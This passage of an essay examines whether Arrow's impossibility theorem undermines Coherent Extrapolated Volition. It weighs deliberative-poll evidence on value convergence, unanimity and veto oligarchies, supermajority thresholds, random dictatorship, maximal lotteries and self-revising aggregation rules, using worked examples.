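| High | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% | −0.6 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the lowest possible score depends on the number of options. If nobody is indifferent, the minimum is two-thirds for three options and one-third for four. But the pattern stayed the same after adjusting for this. Scores clearly rose on the less familiar issues but not on the three that people already knew well.

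The average increase was about 10 percentage points. The largest, from 51.5% to 80.3%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. Half of the New Haven participants discussed tax sharing first, and the other half started with the local airport. In both halves, most or all of the increase on tax sharing came while they were discussing it, which is good evidence that the discussion caused it.

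On the ten issues with a usable test of knowledge, the increase averaged 14.7 points for the half of participants who knew more at the end and 5.2 for the rest. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that knowing more helps, and it counts against the suspicion that participants were just copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

However, the participants didn't come to agree on what to do. The probability that two randomly chosen participants had the same favourite fell on nine of the 13 issues. They did agree more about what they were disagreeing about, which List calls *meta-agreement*. In the paper's example, people discussing energy come to see that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. They can then line up the options in the same way while still wanting different ones.

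The study has limits even as evidence about ordinary politics. Nine of the 13 issues came from polls about electricity in Texas. The researchers could give only rough estimates of statistical error, and they judged for themselves how much attention each issue had received. Even before discussion, every issue had an option that no other option could beat by majority vote, so there was no cycle at the top for discussion to remove.

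That last fact also helps the reply by suggesting that troublesome profiles may be uncommon even without extrapolation. If every ranking were equally likely, cycles would be probable in a large population, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even small departures from this assumption can make them much rarer. List and colleagues cite several authors who argue that real majority cycles are rare, but note that the field as a whole hasn't accepted this.

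In later simulations of rational deliberation, however, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021, *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*) found that when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. Extrapolation might weaken such biases, but only if people wished to be less attached to their own views. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compares 22 citizens' forums and finds that reasoning improved most when group-building activities came before a long period of deliberation. Quality of reasoning is a different measure from single-peakedness, but the finding suggests that results from one weekend format may not carry over to others.

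These polls are very weak evidence about CEV. They offered three to five options written by the organisers, and some sets of options fell naturally along a line, such as less, the same or more air traffic. Possible futures for humanity differ in far more ways, and wiser people might notice more of the differences. Someone who learns that wind turbines kill birds has a new reason for ranking energy sources, which may not fit the line from cheap to clean.

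A weekend also leaves people's characters much as they were, while extrapolation might give them the equivalent of decades of growth in directions they choose. This could bring them much closer together or take them further apart. The familiar issues give us a small reason not to assume they would come closer. The British had long argued about their monarchy, yet only 65% of participants had single-peaked rankings before the weekend, which is about the lowest share possible with three options. The same was true afterwards.

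### Values that may not fit together

The mathematician Olle Häggström raised a different doubt in a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He suggested that human values might be fundamentally incoherent, so that trying to untangle them leads to worse contradictions.

In Häggström's example, nearly everyone would reject a future in which we all lie in bed with electrodes stimulating our pleasure centres, because we would have nothing to strive for. So we want a future, F1, in which something is missing and we can strive for it. But F2, the same future with the missing thing added, must be better, or that thing wouldn't have been worth striving for. F3 improves on F2 in the same way, and the series may end with the electrodes. Häggström didn't know how serious this problem was, and allowed that there might be a way around it.

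This isn't a disagreement between people, so convergence wouldn't solve it and could even make it worse. If everyone preferred F2 to F1, F3 to F2 and so on up to the electrodes, but also preferred F1 to the electrodes, weak Pareto would give the machine the same circular preferences. Arrow's theorem itself doesn't cover this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle any *coherent* individual preferences, and these aren't coherent.

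One step in the example is weak, though. People in F1 may want to reach F2 by their own efforts without preferring a world where a machine has given it to them, just as a climber who wants to get to the top of a mountain may not want a helicopter ride there. One reader of Häggström's argument noticed something similar, that the example counts having more to strive for as an improvement at one step and having less as an improvement at the next. A deeper contradiction may exist, but this example doesn't establish one. As Häggström recognised, such a contradiction would be a problem for any attempt to plan humanity's long-term future, not only for CEV.

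Mitchell Porter, commenting on the 2011 post, doubted that convergence would have a good outcome. He thought human morality was probably a mixture of self-interest, sympathy and *plasticity*, meaning that culture can reshape a person's morals, and that egalitarian values come from culture as a compromise between people who want different things. He expected a person made vastly more intelligent and consistent to drop any inherited values that brought them no benefit, put their own survival first, and look after other people mostly for their own enjoyment. A "democratic" result from CEV would therefore have to come from the culture of the people the machine extrapolated, or from the morals of its designers.

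If Porter is right, people could converge on the same motives and still have no agreement about what the machine should do. Suppose three perfectly selfish people are dividing 100 chocolates:

| Division | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The second and third people prefer Y to X, the first and third prefer Z to Y, and the first and second prefer X to Z. These preferences form a Condorcet cycle even though the three people have identical characters and beliefs. The reply therefore works only if people converge on what the world should be like, not just on what sort of people they are. Yudkowsky's contrast between love and hatred depends on the same distinction.

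Yudkowsky's proposal partly answers Porter, because the machine would extrapolate people together and take account of their wish to be better. Yudkowsky wanted this to capture the social forces that make people nicer. He guessed that most people wish to be better, though he called his reasoning on this point worthless. This does not make the result independent of culture. Yudkowsky accepted that accidents of history, even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, might affect where humanity ended up.

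He also worried that only 20% of people might turn out to care about niceness. The other 80% might then vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. That much agreement would prevent a cycle, so even if convergence fully answered the objection from Arrow's theorem, the result could still be terrible.

### A guarantee or a bet

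When the programmer writes the rule, "values converge" could be a guarantee that extrapolation can produce only well-behaved profiles, or a bet that the actual profile will be well behaved. Neither Yudkowsky's reasons nor the deliberative polls come close to supporting a guarantee. The polls found tendencies, and even after discussion the proportion of people with single-peaked rankings ranged from 33% to 81%.

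A programmer who makes the bet has to decide what happens if it fails. One natural plan is to use majority voting and switch to the flatmates' points rule if there is a cycle. This plan gives a ranking for every profile, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. Suppose three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. There is a cycle, so the machine counts points, and all three options tie. If the third person changes from CAB to ACB, the cycle disappears and A beats B by majority vote. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so the plan breaks IIA.

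The other plan is for the machine to shut down. Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely" if humanity's volition was too chaotic to extrapolate. A machine that shuts down when it finds a cycle gives up unrestricted domain, because it has no collective ranking for some profiles. If values didn't converge, CEV would then fail to work, which is much better than a machine acting on an arbitrary result. Shutting down over any disagreement would be wasteful, however, and the machine might instead act on whatever people did agree about.

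Stopping also creates a temptation to try again with different settings until the volitions agree. Yudkowsky allowed a little of this. The machine could vary how far it extrapolated people and try two orders of evaluation, provided it accepted the first adequate result and a human judge checked the answer. He had good reason to keep the search small. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a LessWrong post about processes that run until they reach a stable answer, points out that errors can make such a process settle too early. For example, reconciling the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom is hard, but it becomes much easier if one of the two values is discarded. A machine that searched long enough for agreement might reach it by discarding a value too.

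## Reply five: act only where people agree

Arbital's article proposes that the machine ignore the areas where people's wishes conflict. If people agree that they don't want to become paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the machine could protect them from the paperclips and let them order their own pizza. If their wishes conflict everywhere, the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of volition and should rethink it. The article warns them against rethinking it a dozen times, because the first version that seemed acceptable would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

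This reply is the closest to Yudkowsky's 2004 account of coherence. It denies premise 6 of the objection, that the rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking of the futures. The ranking stays transitive but is incomplete, so for some pairs of futures there is no collective view about which is better.

### A ranking with gaps

The simplest version ranks A above B only when everyone prefers A to B. It gives a result for any profile, although the result may be that nothing ranks above anything else. It meets weak Pareto by definition, and it meets IIA because the ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. Nobody is a dictator, since one opponent is enough to keep anyone's preference out of the ranking. The ranking is also transitive, because if everyone prefers A to B and B to C, each person's own transitive ranking puts A above C.

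Suppose we add a future D, in which everybody becomes paperclips, to the Condorcet cycle. The three people rank the options ABCD, BCAD and CABD. Majority voting puts A, B and C in a cycle. The unanimity rule puts A, B and C above D but doesn't rank them against one another. This is a small version of Arbital's example.

Unranked options differ from tied ones. Suppose A⁺ is a version of A that everyone finds slightly better. If A and B were tied, A⁺ would have to rank above B. But if A and B are unranked, A⁺ and B can be unranked too, because someone who prefers B to A may still prefer B to A⁺.

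The machine still has candidates when the ranking has gaps. Weymark (1984) points out in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* that any finite list with a transitive ranking includes at least one option that no other option beats. In the example, the unbeaten options are A, B and C, and the ranking provides no basis for choosing between them.

### Everyone gets a veto

Weymark worked out what happens to Arrow's theorem when the collective ranking can have gaps. His version assumes at least three options and a finite number of people. The rule must accept every profile, meet weak Pareto and IIA, and always produce a transitive ranking. There is then exactly one group, the *oligarchy*, with these two powers:

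- If all its members strictly prefer A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- If any member strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking doesn't put B above A or level with it.

So if two members disagree about a pair, the pair stays unranked. Greaves and Lederman's result about comparing lives has the same structure.

The first half of Arrow's proof still works, because it never uses completeness. A group with power over one pair therefore has power over all pairs. Let G be the smallest decisive group, and suppose that Ana, a member, prefers A to B, but the rule puts B above A or level with it. We can now move a third option, C, without changing anyone's view of A and B:

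| People | Where C goes |
|---|---|
| Ana and any other members of G who prefer A to B | Between A and B |
| The other members of G | Below both A and B |
| Everyone outside G | Above both A and B |

Everyone in G prefers A to C, so A ranks above C. By IIA, B is still at least level with A, so B ranks above C. But only the members of G who don't share Ana's view prefer B to C. Their preference prevails over everyone else's, so they form a decisive group smaller than G, which is impossible. (If every member shares Ana's view, A ranks above B anyway.) Ana can therefore block B from ranking above A or level with it.

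A rule that treats people alike can't leave anybody out of the oligarchy, so everyone has a veto. Weymark also shows that if we strengthen Pareto slightly, so that the rule must rank A above B whenever somebody prefers A and nobody prefers B, only one rule that treats people alike remains. It ranks A at least as high as B exactly when every person does. The result extends to cardinal utilities that we can't compare between people, so measuring the strength of Ana's preferences wouldn't change it.

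The more people who have a veto, the fewer pairs of outcomes the machine can rank. If people's rankings were independent and every order were equally likely, five people would agree about a given pair one time in 16, and 30 people about one time in 540 million. Real people agree far more than that, particularly about paperclips. But with eight billion vetoes, one misanthrope who ranks D first would stop the machine from ranking anything above it. Extrapolation might change that person's mind, but then this reply depends on convergence.

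Two other ways of relaxing the ranking requirement do little better. One treats every disagreement as a tie, keeps the ranking complete, and requires only strict preferences to be transitive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard proved that this leads to what he called "liberum veto oligarchies", after the liberum veto, one member's right to block a decision. Weymark notes that when nobody is indifferent between any options, both kinds of oligarchy leave the same options unbeaten.

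The other is to give up transitivity altogether and require only that there be no cycles. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, proved that when there are more options than people, somebody must still be able to veto a certain number of pairs of options. As the number of options grows, the share of pairs they can veto approaches 100%. For eight billion people, the result applies only if there are more than eight billion futures, but distinguishing futures by who lives where would easily produce that many.

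### What happens when people disagree

The machine may have no ranking of two futures, but one of them may happen anyway. The usual answer is to keep the status quo unless everyone prefers a change. If two people are dividing 100 chocolates and each wants all of them, the unanimity rule ranks none of the 101 possible divisions above another, so whoever has the chocolates when the machine starts will keep them.

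Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, discuss this bias in ordinary politics, where two-thirds rules and the like protect whatever is already in place. They quote Brian Barry's complaint: "It would be impossible to get the requisite majority for the status quo, either!" They also describe a symmetrical rule, which requires the same large majority for keeping things as they are as for changing them. Suppose 90 people out of 100 want the machine to cure a disease and 10 don't:

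| Rule | Result | What the rule lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Cure | A veto for minorities |
| 95% needed for a change | No cure | Equal treatment of the two options |
| 95% needed for either option | No decision | A decision whenever one side has more votes |

Goodin and List prove that no rule can have all three features in the last column. For matters that the symmetrical rule leaves open, they suggest, among other options, subsidiarity, which means passing the decision down to smaller units. The smallest unit is one person, as when people choose their own pizza toppings.

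The status quo isn't obvious for a superintelligence. If the machine could cure the disease now and doesn't, people die because of how it treats disagreement. The baseline can't simply be the world without the machine either, because somebody in that world might have built a paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky's distinction between preventing things and making them happen has the same weakness, because the ten objectors want to prevent a cure and the other 90 want to prevent deaths.

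Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that when volitions are too chaotic, a young machine should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, rather than guess. Where humanity's course depends on decisions people haven't yet made, it should keep the options open. This is sensible for decisions that can wait. He also suggested that a machine people lived with should choose a few background rules for the world and leave the details of individual lives alone. His example of a present background rule is that people age, weaken and slowly lose neurons, and he would like to reverse this. Under the unanimity rule, one person who thinks everybody ought to age could prevent the reversal.

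Making ageing optional seems to be the obvious compromise. But leaving private matters to individuals can conflict with acting on what everyone agrees about, as Sen proved in 1970. Suppose there is one tin of anchovies for the pizzas. Ana disapproves of anchovies, and would rather eat them herself than let Dev enjoy them. Dev loves them, but would enjoy watching Ana eat them even more:

| | First | Second | Third |
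|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nobody eats them | Ana eats them | Dev eats them |
| Dev | Ana eats them | Dev eats them | Nobody eats them |

Suppose a topping can go on Ana's pizza, on Dev's or on nobody's. Ana would rather nobody had it than have it herself, so if she decides what goes on her own pizza, "nobody" ranks above "Ana". Dev would rather have it than let nobody have it, so if he decides about his, "Dev" ranks above "nobody". Both prefer "Ana" to "Dev", so weak Pareto ranks "Ana" above "Dev" and completes a cycle. A machine that protects private choices and also acts on every unanimous preference therefore has no consistent ranking, even with only two people.

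CEV may be able to answer this with Yudkowsky's condition that a volition should include only the desires a person would want it to include. Ana and Dev might not want their feelings about each other's dinner to count. If those feelings are excluded, each volition concerns only that person's own pizza, and the machine can let them both choose. But some people do want their views about other people's lives to count, and the proposal doesn't guarantee that extrapolation would change this.

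### Nearly everyone

Arbital's article asks only that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same thing, so a single misanthrope shouldn't be able to block anything. Suppose the machine ranks A above B whenever at least 95% of people prefer A. (Yudkowsky also wanted to weigh strong wishes against weak ones, but that needs a common scale.)

This rule can produce a cycle. Take 20 futures and divide humanity into 20 equal groups, whose rankings are all rotations of one list:

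| Group | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, …, 19, 20 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, …, 20, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, …, 1, 2 |
| … | … |
| 20 | 20, 1, 2, …, 18, 19 |

Everyone except group 2 prefers future 1 to future 2, and everyone except group 3 prefers future 2 to future 3. The pattern continues round to future 20, which everyone except group 1 prefers to future 1. Each of these majorities is exactly 95%.

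Suppose the world is in future 1. The machine moves it to future 20, because 95% of people prefer that, then to 19, then to 18, and so on down to 2. Each of these 19 changes has the support of 95% of people, but 95% also prefer future 1, where the world started, to future 2, where it ends up.

To rule out cycles among *m* options, the required share must be greater than (*m* − 1)/*m*. Under that requirement, a cycle would have at most *m* steps, and fewer than one person in *m* would disagree with each step, so the dissenters would add up to less than the whole population. Somebody would therefore agree with every step, and that person's own preferences would run in a circle, which an ordering can't do. With a lower requirement, *m* equal groups with rotated rankings would produce a cycle, as the 20 groups did.

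For eight billion people, the bound works out as follows:

| Number of futures | Required share | Dissenters allowed on each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 66.7% | Fewer than 2.67 billion |
| 20 | More than 95% | Fewer than 400 million |
| 1 million | More than 99.9999% | Fewer than 8,000 |
| 8 billion or more | 100% | None |

In List's argument about convergence, two-thirds agreement was enough to rule out cycles among any number of options, but people had to agree that strongly about every pair. Here they may be evenly divided on many pairs, which allows longer cycles.

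A threshold above the bound prevents cycles but doesn't make the ranking transitive. Suppose four people rank three options ABC, three rank them BCA and three rank them CAB, and the machine requires 70% agreement. It ranks A above B and B above C, because seven of the ten agree each time. But it doesn't rank A above C, because six of the ten prefer C. Weymark's theorem implies that if the ranking were always transitive, each of the ten would have a veto. The machine would presumably choose A, since it ranks no option above A, even though most people prefer C.

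The 20 rotated groups are contrived, and a machine that used a 95% rule would be unlikely to encounter them. A programmer could also stop the machine from going in circles by making it compare each future only with the starting world. But then many futures may pass the test. If all five flatmates would rather eat anything than go hungry, pizza, curry and noodles each beat no dinner by five votes to none, and the rule doesn't choose between them.

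### Tossing a coin

Arbital's article suggests tossing a coin when two people want different juices and you can bring only one. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, explains that something like this is necessary because, if one person prefers A and the other prefers B, any rule that always picks the same winner must favour one of the people or one of the options.

Arrow's theorem covers only deterministic rules, as jacobt noted in the discussion of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*. In 1978, Salvador Barberà and Hugo Sonnenschein studied rules that turn each profile into a lottery over collective rankings. The chance version of IIA requires that the probability of A ranking above B depend only on how people rank those two options. They proved that if such a rule also satisfies Pareto, each group of people has a power, which is the probability that the group gets its way on a pair of options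 when its members agree and everyone else disagrees with them. A group's power is the same for every pair.

This is much less bleak than Arrow's theorem, because people can share the power equally. *Sophisticated Preference Aggregation* (Sanver and Selçuk 2007) places such rules in a family that ranges from one person having all the power to everyone having an equal share. The standard example of equal power is *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and copies their ranking. In the Condorcet cycle, it ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, each with probability 2/3. These probabilities are consistent because whichever person the machine picks has a transitive ranking.

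A rule that treats people alike cannot give large majorities more than their share, for example by letting 95% of people get their way 99% of the time. The 20 rotated groups show why. Each of the 20 majorities must have the same chance of winning, but a transitive ranking can match at most 19 of them, because matching all 20 would make it a cycle. Each majority therefore wins at most 95% of the time, and the other 5% of people must have at least a 5% chance of getting their way, however much everyone else dislikes the result.

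With enough options, random dictatorship is almost the only rule that meets the conditions. Sprumont (2025), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, reports that unanimity and the chance version of IIA essentially characterise it, and credits the details to a 1980 paper by Andrew McLennan. In random dictatorship, a group's power is the sum of its members' powers. *A reexamination of additivity of power in randomized social preference* (2003) derives this additivity from conditions close to the two that Arrow used in 1950 in place of Pareto.

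*Distribution of power under stochastic social choice rules* extends a random dictatorship result to menus of every size, provided there are at least two more options than people. The paper doesn't present this as an impossibility result, because a random dictator may not be as objectionable as a permanent one. That is fair for a committee that meets every week, since each member will get a turn, but a machine that settles humanity's future may draw a dictator only once.

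The minority's guaranteed chance can also do great harm. Arbital's article mentions Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament whose members bargain with one another. If they fail to reach a deal, one member chosen at random decides everything. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this fallback is dangerous when a few people want to hurt everyone else. If 1% of people would create a hell for the rest, and heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth −100, then the random draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everybody else. They would do better to give the 1% all the resources in the universe in return for a promise not to build hell. Yudkowsky accepted this as a sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator.

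Brandt notes that we can treat the probabilities as shares of something divisible, such as time or money. This would reduce the danger, because the 1% would control 1% of the resources instead of having a 1% chance of controlling everything. But they might still use their share to create new people and torment them.

The other is a *maximal lottery*, which Brandt defines as one that no other lottery would beat in an expected majority vote. If some option beats every other by majority, a maximal lottery always picks it, so a hell that 99% of people oppose has no chance. It makes a weighted random choice only when there is no such option. Suppose two people rank the options ABC, two rank them BCA and one ranks them CAB. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/5, and B and C with probability 1/5 each.

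This lottery depends on which options are available. If C weren't available, A would win for certain by three votes to two, so adding C raises B's chance from 0 to 1/5. Under random dictatorship, adding an option never raises another option's chance, because it can't make anyone's choice switch from A to B. When choosing from pairs, the maximal lottery also picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with certainty, and no lottery over transitive rankings could produce those choices. The maximal lottery avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up the collective ranking, and it lets 51% of people overrule the other 49% every time.

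### Letting the first rule choose its successor

Yudkowsky meant the programmers' rule to be temporary. In 2004 he wanted the first version of the machine to work out what code humanity would like it to run, and then to run that code, which might not extrapolate volitions at all. The programmers would only need a rule good enough to find a better one, and a rule that occasionally violated IIA might suffice.

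But the first rule still has to combine people's wishes, and Arrow's theorem applies to any kind of option, including rules. Suppose three possible successor rules would lead to the futures A, B and C. If three people's rankings of those futures form a Condorcet cycle, and each person judges a rule by the future it leads to, their rankings of the rules will form the same cycle.

People can sometimes agree on a method when they disagree about the answer. In Arbital's example, two scientists disagree about the mass of an electron. Millikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would accept a machine that assumes the other's figure or a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams, but they could agree on a machine that works out the mass from evidence. According to the article, reaching this agreement is easier before the machine has given its answer.

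That is a good argument that people today might agree to build CEV, since none of them knows what it would do. It works less well for choosing the second rule. Extrapolated people are supposed to have the same information as the machine, so they may be able to predict the outcome under each successor. They would have to care about fair methods for their own sake, not just about getting their way.

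The first rule can also determine which successors are possible. Suppose the flatmates have a standing order for curry. Ana, Ben and Cleo would change it to pizza under majority voting, but Dev and Eve would block the change under a rule that requires unanimity. The flatmates now vote on which of these two rules to use in future. If they start with majority voting, they keep it by three votes to two, and if they start with unanimity, they keep that because Dev and Eve refuse to give it up. The flatmates therefore end up with whichever rule they started with, although everybody's wishes are the same in both cases.

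Yudkowsky recognised that different starting rules might lead to different outcomes, though he thought they might also all reach much the same one. He worried about a first rule that would need "unrealistic unanimity" before people could replace it. Unanimity is the hardest rule to replace, even though it looks like the most cautious one for a programmer to start with. Letting a bare majority replace the rule makes change too easy, because 51% of people could use it once to install a rule that ignores everyone else.

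Self-revision is worth including because it gives humanity a way to correct some of the programmers' mistakes. But it doesn't resolve the objection from Arrow's theorem, because the programmers still have to decide which of Arrow's conditions the first rule will break, and they have to decide before there is a machine to consult.
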